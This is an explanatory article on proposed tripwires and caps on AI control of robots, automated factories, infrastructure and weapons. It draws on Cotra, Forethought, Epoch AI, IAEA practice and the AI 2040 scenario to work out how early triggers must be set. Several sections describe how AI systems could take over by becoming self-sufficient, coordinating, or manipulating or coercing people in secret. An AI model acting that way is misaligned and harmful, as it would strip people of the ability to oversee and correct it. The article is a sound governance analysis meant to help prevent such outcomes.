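# Proposed tripwires on AI control of physical infrastructure and weapons

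## What a tripwire on physical power is, and why some people want one

In debates about artificial intelligence, a tripwire is an observable condition set in advance and tied to a stated response. Most tripwires that AI companies and governments have discussed concern what a model can do, such as whether it could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Other proposals concern physical power: how many robots AI systems run, which factories build more robots without people, whether AI systems operate power grids, and whether they can fire weapons. The people behind these proposals fear that AI systems could gain so much hard power, meaning the ability to compel by physical means, that people could no longer take back control even by force. A useful tripwire goes off well before that point of no return.

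A red line is an outcome that should never occur, such as an AI system launching a nuclear weapon on its own. A tripwire is a condition that triggers a response before a red line is crossed, early enough for the response to work. If the condition is based on a measured quantity, the value that sets off the tripwire is the trigger level. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government wanted no company's AI systems ever to run more than a million robots, and ordered inspections of any company that passed 200,000. More than a million would be the red line, and 200,000 would be the trigger level. If a company could go from 200,000 robots to more than a million before the inspectors finished their work, the tripwire would be useless, even if the count were accurate.

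### Tripwires on what a model can do

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Karnofsky (2024) defines a tripwire as a capability that triggers an "if-then commitment". If a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development if necessary. Karnofsky proposes six such capabilities, of which two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, one concerns persuasion, and one is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research itself. Each had to be something that might emerge fairly soon and had to connect to a plausible threat of very high damage. Karnofsky looked for a non-trivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.

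Karnofsky pairs the tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest tests of a capability that anyone could run in practice. For the first weapons tripwire, the test might be whether a model can guide an amateur through every step of a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. If the model passed, no practical test would remain to show whether it is dangerous outside the laboratory, so the developer should arguably assume that it is and act accordingly.

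None of the six concerns physical assets under an AI system's control. Karnofsky pictures future AI as a remote worker that can write code, make plans and use the internet but can't do jobs that require a physical presence. The paper mentions power and water plants only as targets for hackers. It also sets aside enforcement, transparency and accountability, which matter more when the things to monitor are in factories, substations and barracks, outside the developer's own premises.

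An AI system's capability does not determine how much physical control it has. A developer might train a model that could run a power station while the utility keeps its human staff. That would trigger a capability test, but a count of AI-run power stations would stay at zero. Or an army might hand weapons to mediocre AI systems that would score below the limit on every capability test. Such systems could still be dangerous in large numbers. The Cold Takes blog essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and have more resources, and would have the advantage if they coordinated.

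### The argument from self-sufficiency

The case for watching physical power starts from AI's dependence on people, who build, power and repair the chips and buildings it runs on. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving notes in its research on robotics that physical routes to harm today mostly run through humans, and that the most dangerous actions need several people to go along with them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, debated this dependence with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* She guessed that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, and would like somebody to do the count properly.

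Cotra set out the next step in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots behind them, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Besides keeping the existing machines running, the systems would have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips, put up buildings to house them, and find new power and raw materials as the old sources ran out. AI systems that killed everyone before they could do all this would also destroy themselves, so self-sufficiency has to come before human extinction.

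Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control while still needing people for key physical tasks, although Coefficient Giving cites her for the wider claim that any durable AI takeover requires self-sufficiency. She notes that AI systems might get the machinery they lack by manipulating or coercing people, perhaps in secret. Human rulers have always depended on the labour of the people they ruled. The argument that AI systems must first be self-sufficient therefore holds strictly only for extinction. In other kinds of takeover, needing people makes control harder to keep, because people can stop work or cut the power.

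Robots would remove that dependence, and weapons would remove much of people's ability to respond. Coefficient Giving imagines a robot army that needs no people to run or repair it and can reach even remote islands. It argues that such an army would face far fewer obstacles than an AI system that has to work through human intermediaries. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages on the way to that point, defined by what would happen to a sector's output if everyone who works in it left. At "adequacy", output would fall but not to zero, because the machines could for the first time keep going without people, if poorly. At "parity", removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise once the people had gone, as in chess, where a human partner now makes a computer play worse. Once AI production itself, from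 power plants to chip factories, reaches supremacy, Cotra expects every country to rely on an entirely automated military, and thinks AI systems could then trivially take over if they wanted to.

If all this is right, AI systems' growing control of robots, factories and weapons is a visible sign that a point of no return is approaching, and governments could set trigger levels for it. Full self-sufficiency would be a poor trigger, though. Cotra warns against waiting for it before adopting safeguards. She also expects an ambiguous period in which many robots are operating and nobody can say how replaceable the few remaining people are. Experts might still be arguing over whether the trigger had been reached when the time to respond ran out.

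People disagree about how soon any of this will matter. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty, with a median of fifty years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never comes. They disagree mostly about robots' bodies and repair. Lee points to Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago but still haven't. He expects factories to keep pairing specialised machines with a person who does the last one per cent of the job. Cotra thinks robots' brains are a bigger bottleneck than their bodies, and that AI progress will ease it.

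Both of them, however, named physical evidence that would change their minds, including the number of humanoid robots, their cost, the quality of their hands, and the share of chip and power production that runs without people. That is a reason to track these measures whichever of the two is right, although how much warning a robot count gives depends on how fast robot production grows.

### Harm that no robot count would show

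An AI system could do great harm before any of these numbers changed, because people will do things for it. Coefficient Giving acknowledges this in a footnote. Some people have come to believe that an AI system is sentient, formed an emotional bond with it and tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes. This has led to at least one alleged wrongful-death case against an AI lab. An AI system might also get people to act for it by paying them. Cotra asked Lee to imagine a workforce of unskilled people wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces, doing whatever an AI system told them. Lee thought this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, though he hoped people would refuse. He put the number of workers in the tens of millions, while Cotra had suggested a thousand.

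A catastrophe also doesn't require many machines. Coefficient Giving suggests that a robotic system capable of targeted attacks on world leaders, or of running biological laboratories by itself, may already be dangerous enough, and neither would show up in a national total. Karnofsky's first tripwire describes a disaster caused by a malicious amateur with good advice and no robots. Cotra raises the stranger possibility that superintelligent systems could skip robots by directing laboratory research towards tiny, self-replicating, partly biological machines. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability, while Lee thinks it could need a new technological paradigm that takes decades to develop.

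These objections narrow the uses of a physical tripwire. A low and steady robot count is evidence against one kind of disaster, in which AI systems overpower people and carry on without them. It is no evidence about the risk of engineered pandemics or manipulated staff, so a government would be wrong to relax its testing of models because the count was low.

### Quantity, authority and dependence

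A tripwire on physical power can watch three different things, and a reading on one of them says little about the others.

The simplest tripwires measure quantity, such as how many robots or armed drones of a stated kind are working, or how many factories make them without human labour. Proposed caps on robot production are of this kind. Counting is feasible if owners report honestly, but a total doesn't show what the machines can do. RAND, a US research institute, has proposals on dangerous combinations of robot abilities that a count would not reveal. Lee's forecast points to another weakness. If the number of specialised robots soared but each one still needed a person to load it, a quantity tripwire would go off even though people were as indispensable as before.

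Authority means how far an AI system is allowed to act, from only advising, to acting after a person approves, to acting unless a person vetoes, to acting alone. One system with the authority to launch a nuclear missile matters more than a million robot vacuum cleaners. Proposals to limit authority tend to be outright bans, especially on autonomous weapons. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy blog, also lists operating critical infrastructure without human oversight among the uses to prohibit. Critical infrastructure means systems such as electricity and water, whose failure endangers a population. Limits on authority are hard to verify because authority is set by software settings and standing orders, which satellites can't photograph. Even where the rules require a person's approval, a system is in effect acting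 alone if its operator approves every recommendation without reading it.

Dependence covers both whether people could still run a system by hand and how many people AI systems still need. A city that has let its water engineers go and removed the manual controls cannot simply switch the AI off, even if its rules require human approval. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole chain of AI production, work out how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems, and track that number over time. She argues that it matters a great deal whether AI systems need a million people or a thousand, because once they need only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to keep them running.

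A dependence measure would therefore capture some of the danger from people an AI has persuaded, which a robot count misses. Cotra expects such weaker milestones to be more useful to policymakers than self-sufficiency, but they are also the hardest to measure. Lee points out that if a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. A complete tally would have to follow such chains through much of the world economy.

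Each of these tripwires needs a definition precise enough to test. The OECD blog essay recommends defining what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. It treats "power-seeking" by an AI system as hard to define, since a system might gather more computing power for an innocent task, and self-replication as easier, since copying involves identifiable actions. Counting robots is harder than it looks, because someone has to decide whether a driverless car or a warehouse arm is a robot.

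### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to reach an international agreement on limits for AI, or "red lines", with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reported more than 200 signatories at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and predicted that turning the words into action would be difficult. By mid-2026 the campaign listed more than 300 prominent figures and over 90 organisations. The Call has no legal force.

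It also endorses no particular red line. The campaign's website offers examples, and the two most relevant to physical power concern authority. One would forbid delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI systems. The other would forbid weapons that kill without meaningful human control, a contested standard that requires a person to understand, decide on and be able to stop a use of force. Another example, a ban on AI systems that nobody can shut down immediately if control is lost, is closer to dependence. No example limits the number of robots or automated factories, and critical infrastructure appears only as something that AI-driven cyberattacks might disrupt. None of the examples includes a tripwire, meaning an earlier sign that should set off a response.

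The organisers' timetable was more modest than their demand. They hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and that a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would produce a clear and verifiable list. By the end of the year, they hoped that either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would open talks on a treaty. Even if all of this had happened, negotiations would only have started by the deadline, and enforcement would have come later. In its first six months the campaign held six workshops in five countries, including a session of the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law. It reports that loss of control and lethal autonomous weapons came up as concerns at every workshop.

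As of late November 2026 governments had not agreed on any red lines, though they were paying the subject much more attention. In early September Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called on the countries that host AI development to agree on such lines and asked "where is the action?", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. Later that month leaders and ministers from more than 20 countries, along with the European Commission, signed a joint statement, one version of which is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Those thresholds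 would act as a tripwire, but they again concern what models can do, and the response to crossing them would be a meeting.

Neither the United States nor China signed. President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The two countries reached their own deal that month, which the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes as a narrow one on AI incidents.

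Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that on 24 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that humans alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and repeated his call to negotiate a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. He has also asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That deadline would fall in November 2027, almost eleven months after the Call's.

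## Setting the trigger early enough to act on it

A government setting a numerical physical tripwire would have to decide how far below the red line to put it. The stock of robots or factories keeps growing during the response, so the gap must be wide enough for countermeasures to take effect before the stock reaches the red line. The size of the gap depends on the stock's doubling time and on the response time, which is the time from reaching the trigger level until countermeasures take effect.

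### The timing rule

Suppose that the robot stock doubles every D months, that the response takes T months, and that X is the level to avoid. If N robots are working when the tripwire goes off, the stock will double T/D times before the response takes effect, and will by then have reached N × 2^(T/D). For that figure to stay at or below X, the trigger level can be no higher than:

X × 2^(−T/D)

Every doubling that fits into the response time therefore halves the trigger level.

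Suppose, using invented figures, that X is 10 million robots and T is 18 months. If the stock doubles every six years, the trigger can be as high as about 8.4 million robots. It drops to about 3.5 million if the stock doubles every twelve months, and to 1.25 million if it doubles every six months, the pace allowed by a proposed cap of fourfold growth a year. If the stock doubles every month, the trigger is about 38 robots.

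The response time has four parts. Owners have to report their robots, and under quarterly reporting a fleet could pass the trigger level the day after a count and go unnoticed for three months. Inspectors then have to check the figure and find out who or what controls the machines. A government has to decide what to do, perhaps after hearing an appeal. Finally, the measure has to take effect, which happens only when the stock stops growing, and factories may keep finishing half-built robots after the order arrives. The 18 months in the illustration might be four months for reporting, three for checking, five for deciding and six for taking effect.

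Shortening these steps helps most when growth is fast. With monthly doubling, cutting the response time from 18 months to six would raise the trigger from 38 robots to about 156,000, which a regulator could work with. A government could spend much less time deciding if it wrote the response into law beforehand.

Underestimating the growth rate is more dangerous than overestimating it. Suppose the government expects the stock of robots to double every twelve months and sets the trigger at 3.5 million, but the stock doubles every six. About 28 million robots will be working by the time the response takes effect. If the government instead expects the stock to double every six months and sets the trigger at 1.25 million, but it doubles every twelve, the response takes effect with about 3.5 million robots at work, far short of the red line. A government unsure of the growth rate should therefore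 assume a fast one, even though it may then act earlier than it needed to.

The rule also relies on smooth growth. The number of robots under AI control could jump overnight, without any new robots being built, if a company sent a software update that handed a million human-operated machines to an AI system. Counting every robot that could accept such an update, whoever runs it today, would be safer.

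### How fast factories run by people could grow

People still run the factories that make robots, which limits how short the doubling time can get. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how quickly output could rise if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They compared today's growth with past surges in the production of complicated goods, and worked out which factories and components would run short.

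The table gives their estimates for 2025. The last column applies the timing rule with an 18-month response.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of output | Highest safe trigger, as a share of the red line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months | 13% |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months | 29% |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months | 69% |
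| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months | 74% |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months | 88% |

These doubling times are for yearly output, whereas a limit on robots would normally apply to the stock. The two double at the same pace once growth has been steady for a while, which the last column assumes. When output suddenly accelerates, growth in the stock lags because most of the stock is still older machines, so output gives the earlier warning.

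Denain and Rivière don't trust the humanoid figure as a trend. It starts from a tiny base, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the machines can't yet do much useful work. They consider the quadruped figure more reliable, since customers already use these robots for inspection and security.

Historical surges show how much a sudden rise in demand might speed up production. During the Second World War, yearly growth in US output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold for fighter planes and from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold for tanks. US synthetic rubber output went from almost no growth to 4.65-fold a year, though the industry still took four years to build. In the cases judged most comparable to robots, the rise in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. The same change would cut doubling times to 5 to 8 months for quadruped robots and 10 to 16 months for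 robot arms, drones and wheeled robots.

Synthetic rubber, the fastest of these surges, had a doubling time of a little over five months. At that rate, if a response took 18 months, the trigger would need to be at about a tenth of the red line. A count could therefore still work as a tripwire if robot production grew as fast as war industries did, provided somebody set the trigger low enough.

Building factories adds further delay. A new one can take as little as six to nine months in China, though ten to twelve is more usual, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need roughly 20 times the floor space of Tesla's Texas factory, about 40,000 construction workers, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the plants. Construction on that scale would be hard for inspectors to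 miss. But Ukraine's wartime production of first-person-view drones began in artisan workshops and grew to more than 2 million a year, and a tripwire tied to factory construction could miss a surge like that.

The components in shortest supply are precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint that trade speed for turning force. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about 3 million of the planetary type a year, and each humanoid in the estimate uses six, so even if all of them went into humanoids, production could not exceed about 500,000 humanoids a year, some 30 times the number made in 2025. Denain and Rivière expect this ceiling to rise because making reducers requires neither clean rooms nor the precision of chipmaking. They think a 10- to 30-fold increase in reducer output is plausible by 2030 if demand surges. A regulator could watch orders for these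 gears as an early sign of rising humanoid production, although designers may find ways to use fewer.

Taking the constraints together, they imagined a demand shock at the end of 2027 and estimated how fast factories could be producing humanoids three years later. A rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year seemed clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while anything above 15 million would need unusual luck. At the plausible rate, factories would make 10 million humanoids, the illustrative red line, in one to two years. An 18-month response that began when production reached that rate might only just be fast enough.

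All these estimates assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers are in charge. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots building robots, which they expect to shorten the timelines after the first few waves of production.

### When robots build the robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, starts where the Epoch AI estimates stop and describes three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, watching them through phones or other sensors and advising them in real time. Better workers, better-run firms and a larger manual workforce might together raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots replace the workers, and factories make more factories without human labor. In the third, very small machines build things faster than large ones can.

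The number of robots would hardly change in the first stage, even though factories could be producing several times as many goods, including parts for later robots. A government that watched only the number of robots would enter the second stage with less time to act than it thought.

For the second stage, Forethought estimated how quickly robots could double in number with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour to direct them. One method compares the value that US manufacturing adds in a year with the value of its buildings and machines. The ratio is about one half, so if factories made only more factories and machines, their capital would double in roughly two years. Better direction by AI systems might cut this to a year or less. The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 worth of work a year would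 take five months. Building new factories in a hurry would stretch that to between one and two years, and savings on human planning and management would bring it back to about a year.

The note is inconsistent about the first doubling time. Its main text suggests about a year, while its appendix ends with "a few years". Either would be much faster than the most recent doubling of the world's robots, which took six years, but would still leave enough time for a count to work.

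Growth might speed up, however. Forethought expects the growth rate itself to double after every one to five doublings of the stock, based on records of how costs fall as industries gain experience. At the fast end of that range, if the first doubling took twelve months, the second would take six and the third three. The stock would quadruple in 18 months, so the trigger in the illustration would have to be 2.5 million robots instead of 3.5 million. If the response then arrived three months late, there would already be 20 million robots.

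The note suggests that robots, at their fastest, might one day double in number in days or weeks, since in good conditions rats can double in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. The illustrative trigger is about 1,200 robots if the doubling time is six weeks, and less than one robot if it is anything under three weeks.

In the online discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, a commenter identified only as Thomas called even these estimates "systematically too slow" and asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible way to copy a body. An author agreed that the biological figures were not an upper bound. The true limit might be faster, because engineers could outdo evolution, or slower, because fruit flies may be too simple to rebuild an economy. The author added that the estimates are too fast in one respect, because they assume that robots put all their output into making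 more robots, whereas people today reinvest only about 20 per cent of what they produce. At that rate, doublings would take five times as long.

Other commenters looked for physical limits. One argued that a factory powered by solar panels can't double faster than the panels can gather the energy needed to make new ones, which takes one to four years with current technology. Another replied that this limit applies only to present-day panels, since some plant species copy themselves in days. A third pointed to mines, which commonly need more than a decade of exploration and studies, then over four years of planning and construction. The author answered that slow projects can still be large, and that mining would keep pace with robots that double every year if each three-year round of construction multiplied the number of mines by eight.

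The energy and mining objections seem strong against monthly doubling in the first years of automation, when robots would depend on existing kinds of mines and power plants. They apply less to what AI systems might design later. A government can't determine in advance whether monthly doubling will be possible, and shortening the doubling time from a year to a month lowers the illustrative trigger from 3.5 million robots to 38. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 alone, so a trigger of 38 would already be met when the law took effect.

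When growth could be that fast, a count fails as a tripwire, so the trigger has to be an event that comes before the growth. The obvious candidate is the first factory that can copy itself without human labour. This would need careful definition, because Forethought expects the copying to be done by a whole array of factories, making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, rather than by any single robot or building. An inspector would have to judge whether the array as a whole still needed people, which is hard to do and is also why full self-sufficiency is a poor trigger.

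A tripwire tied to an event must also leave time to respond. If one self-copying factory doubled every month, it would become more than 260,000 factories in 18 months. The tripwire would have to go off before the first such factory existed, for example when a company applied to build a plant that its own robots would run, or when it first removed people from the last stage of making a robot. Requiring permission before construction would be safest, because the company would have to wait while officials decided.

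### How nuclear inspectors set a quantity and a deadline

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to bombs. For decades it has worked with a fixed quantity and a deadline. The "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material at which nobody can rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

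The deadline comes from the "conversion time", which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA puts it at 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for purified compounds, one to three months for material in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates are for the worst case, in which the state has already built its secret workshops and tested the other parts of the bomb. In its 2001 safeguards glossary, the agency set matching goals of detecting a diversion within one month for fresh material directly usable in a weapon, three months for such material in spent fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or processing. Those goals determined how often inspectors visited. The IAEA allowed more time for detection in states where it had found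 no sign of undeclared material or activities.

A regulator of robots could copy much of this approach. It could define a dangerous quantity, estimate the shortest plausible time from a breach to a disaster, and schedule inspections to fit. It could also use the agency's sampling formula. If a company declared 10,000 robots as under human control but 100 of them were acting alone, inspectors who examined 228 at random would have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of those 100. The inspectors would still need a test that could recognise a robot acting alone, and sampling declared robots would not detect any kept in a hidden warehouse.

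The nuclear deadlines have a serious weakness, however. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) points out that the one-month detection goal is longer than the 7 to 10 days in which a state could make metal parts. Cochran thinks the conversion estimate is realistic because, by his reckoning, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also argues that both periods are far too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or even for the agency's staff to report to its board and the board to the UN Security Council. The detection goal covers the time for reporting and checking, but not for deciding on a response or for that response to take effect. Cochran also wanted the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium cut to about an eighth of their values.

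Robots also differ from plutonium in ways that make the problem harder. Stored plutonium doesn't multiply, but a stock of self-copying factories keeps growing while inspectors write their report. Physicists can calculate roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs. There is no comparable calculation for how many robots could overpower a country, because that depends on their abilities, their weapons and the people opposing them. Converting nuclear material for use in a weapon also takes at least days, whereas a company could switch its delivery robots to a different AI system in minutes.

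Inspectors need access to meet even a well-designed deadline. Liechtenstein (2026), in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, reported for the Associated Press that the agency had been unable to verify Iran's stock of near weapons-grade uranium since Israeli and US strikes in June 2025. By mid-November 2026 that gap had reached 17 months, although the detection goal for this type of material is one month. Iran said that talks on resuming inspections could not go ahead while the United States was threatening further attacks. For a robot tripwire, a missing report or a locked gate should therefore count as a trigger in its own right. The 2001 glossary lists refusal of access among the anomalies that might point to a diversion. The case also shows that a forceful response can deprive inspectors of the information they need to judge whether it worked.

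### False alarms

Setting a trigger lower gives more time to act but produces more false alarms. The IAEA decides in advance how likely its statistical tests may be to wrongly suggest that material is missing, and generally keeps that probability small, for example at 1 per cent. Even at that rate, frequent inspections would produce many false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that inspectors visited 1,000 robot factories four times a year and each visit had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. They would have about 40 false alarms a year to investigate. If only one factory was breaking the rules, nearly every alarm would be false.

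Better measurement can reduce this kind of error, but even an accurate count can raise an alarm about harmless machines. The 33 million wheeled robots made in 2025 would have exceeded a general limit of 10 million, although most were vacuum cleaners. A narrower category, such as robots able to assemble other robots, would prevent many of these alarms, but it would also give manufacturers a reason to design machines that fall just outside the definition.

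How disruptive an alarm is depends on the response it requires. If the response is a factory shutdown, officials will want a high trigger and may hesitate even when it is reached. If the response is a phone call and an inspection within a fortnight, they can set the trigger much lower and tolerate many false alarms. A sequence of triggers could require mild responses at low levels and drastic ones at higher levels, as long as each leaves enough time for the next.

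### Concrete lines and the danger they stand for

AI researchers have raised a related problem about limits on AI that automates AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. It defines a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response if crossed, which is closer to a tripwire. The researchers disagreed about whether such lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw difficulties.

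The main difficulty was specifying the red lines. The more precisely a line is defined, for instance as a score on a particular test, the less closely it matches the danger it stands for. A vague line such as "autonomous self-improvement" matches the danger better, but nobody knows how to measure it. One interviewee worried that lines drawn too early would hold back useful work, while lines drawn too late would be useless. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because everybody can see how a simple rule works. Some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

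This group is small and self-selected. The team invited 182 people, found many of the 25 participants through personal contacts or recommendations, and didn't ask them about robots. The reasoning still applies to robots. A rule of "no more than 100,000 humanoids" is easy to check, but a company could get around it by putting two arms on a wheeled base. A rule of "no self-sufficient AI population" describes the danger well, but nobody can check it with a simple count. A tripwire at the first self-copying factory falls somewhere between these two.

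Existing limits on AI models are vaguer. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that most AI thresholds are qualitative or based on capabilities, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" that nobody can enforce consistently. They also warn that a capability is only a source of risk, and that actual harm depends on who uses it, against whom, and what defences are in place. This is also true of robots. Counting them would make a limit precise, but a regulator would still have to show that a given number of a given type brought people closer to losing control.

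One remedy is to revise the lines as evidence comes in. Several researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed preferred mandatory reporting and monitoring to fixed limits, so that governments could adapt as AI developed. Physical tripwires require reporting first anyway, because the timing rule depends on how fast the stock is growing. A regulator can estimate that only from at least two reliable counts, taken some months apart and well before the stock nears the trigger.

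## Caps on robots and automated factories

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026, is one of the few proposals that set a numerical cap on robots. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the group, which is best known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario in which a race to build superintelligent AI goes badly wrong. *AI 2040* describes what its six authors recommend governments do instead, which they call Plan A. They don't predict that it will happen.

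In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. They move nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side can inspect, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. The deal also covers robots because AI systems no cleverer than the best human experts could still set off explosive industrial growth. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the dangers in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). If the US economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years and could easily crush its rival. Somebody could also turn unmonitored medical technology into biological weapons. And if the deal collapsed, a country with a large robot workforce could quickly rebuild any chip factories it had lost.

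### How the cap would work

Under Plan A, AI-run industry may operate only in special economic zones, which the participating countries monitor much as they monitor data centres. Production of robots and computing power may grow no more than fourfold a year. The US cap in 2032 is 80 million robots, roughly one for every four Americans, and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s, an Nvidia AI chip from 2022. Firms need a permit for each robot, and demand is so high that a permit costs about $200,000. Governments auction the permits and use the proceeds to pay citizens a dividend, according to Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*.

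The 80 million could mean robots in use or robots built that year. The two figures are close at this pace, because if the stock quadruples every year, three-quarters of all robots are less than a year old.

A summary of Kokotajlo's interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, gives a different limit, one doubling a year. This may refer to the whole economy, which grows by about 85 per cent a year at this stage of the scenario. The difference affects where to set a tripwire, because faster growth requires a lower trigger level.

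Both limits are loose by present standards. Robot output now doubles about every three years on average, according to Denain and Rivière. They thought it plausible that factories run by people could surge to making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year worldwide, which would still fit easily under a US cap of 80 million in 2032. The cap would start to matter once robots were building robots. Forethought thinks robot numbers could then eventually double in days or weeks.

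That is also when a tripwire would most need the cap. If firms obeyed a legal limit of fourfold growth a year, the doubling time could not fall below six months, whatever the technology allowed, and regulators could plan their response around that figure. The limit would have to apply monthly, at about 12 per cent growth, which compounds to fourfold over a year. An annual limit would let factories build the whole year's allowance in January.

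The cap never stops the number of robots from growing. If the US allowance kept quadrupling after 2032, it would reach 320 million robots in 2033, nearly one per American, and about 5 billion in 2035. The AI Futures Project can accept such numbers because it wants time for research on making AI systems trustworthy. Governments would then hand those systems a good deal of control in about 2040. Anyone who thinks that handover should never happen would also want a fixed red line.

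### Permit prices and lost growth

The price of a permit shows how much a firm expects to gain from one more robot, beyond the cost of building it. Forethought's illustrative robot pays for itself in five months. A $200,000 permit would extend that to 15 months, which is still a very quick payback. Firms might bid far more than $200,000, unless robots had become so plentiful that each one's work was worth much less.

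At $200,000 each, permits for 60 million new robots would raise $12 trillion, or about $35,000 for every American. That could cover the citizens' dividend described in Astral Codex Ten, which starts at $25,000 a person in 2033. The sales would also give voters and finance ministries a reason to want higher caps, because every extra million permits would bring in another $200 billion if the price held.

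An obvious objection to a cap is that it would slow growth, which the AI Futures Project doesn't dispute. In its economic model, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s with limits on AI and robot production, and would grow more without them. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group are "not exactly de-growthers", but that people who want the abundance must first avoid the risks. Alexander argues that even with the limits, the economy would grow faster than most AI enthusiasts expect it to grow without any.

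Both the objection and that reply depend on a forecast of explosive growth. If robots multiply more slowly than the cap allows, permits cost next to nothing and the economy loses little. But even if hardly anybody was building robots, a manufacturer that wanted AI systems to run its existing plant would have to move it to one of the zones or persuade the government to draw one around it. For a small firm, that could be a heavier burden than the permits.

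### What counts as a robot

The standard industry definition of a robot covers powered mechanisms that can be programmed to move in at least two axes, have some autonomy and move about their environment to do a task. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, cites this definition in a submission to a US investigation of imports of robots and industrial machinery. It notes that the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association, explicitly excludes drones, self-driving cars and smart washing machines.

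A cap that followed this practice would not cover armed drones and driverless lorries, which could matter a great deal in a struggle for control. A much wider definition would include so many robot vacuum cleaners that they would overwhelm the scheme, and no owner would pay $200,000 for permission to run one.

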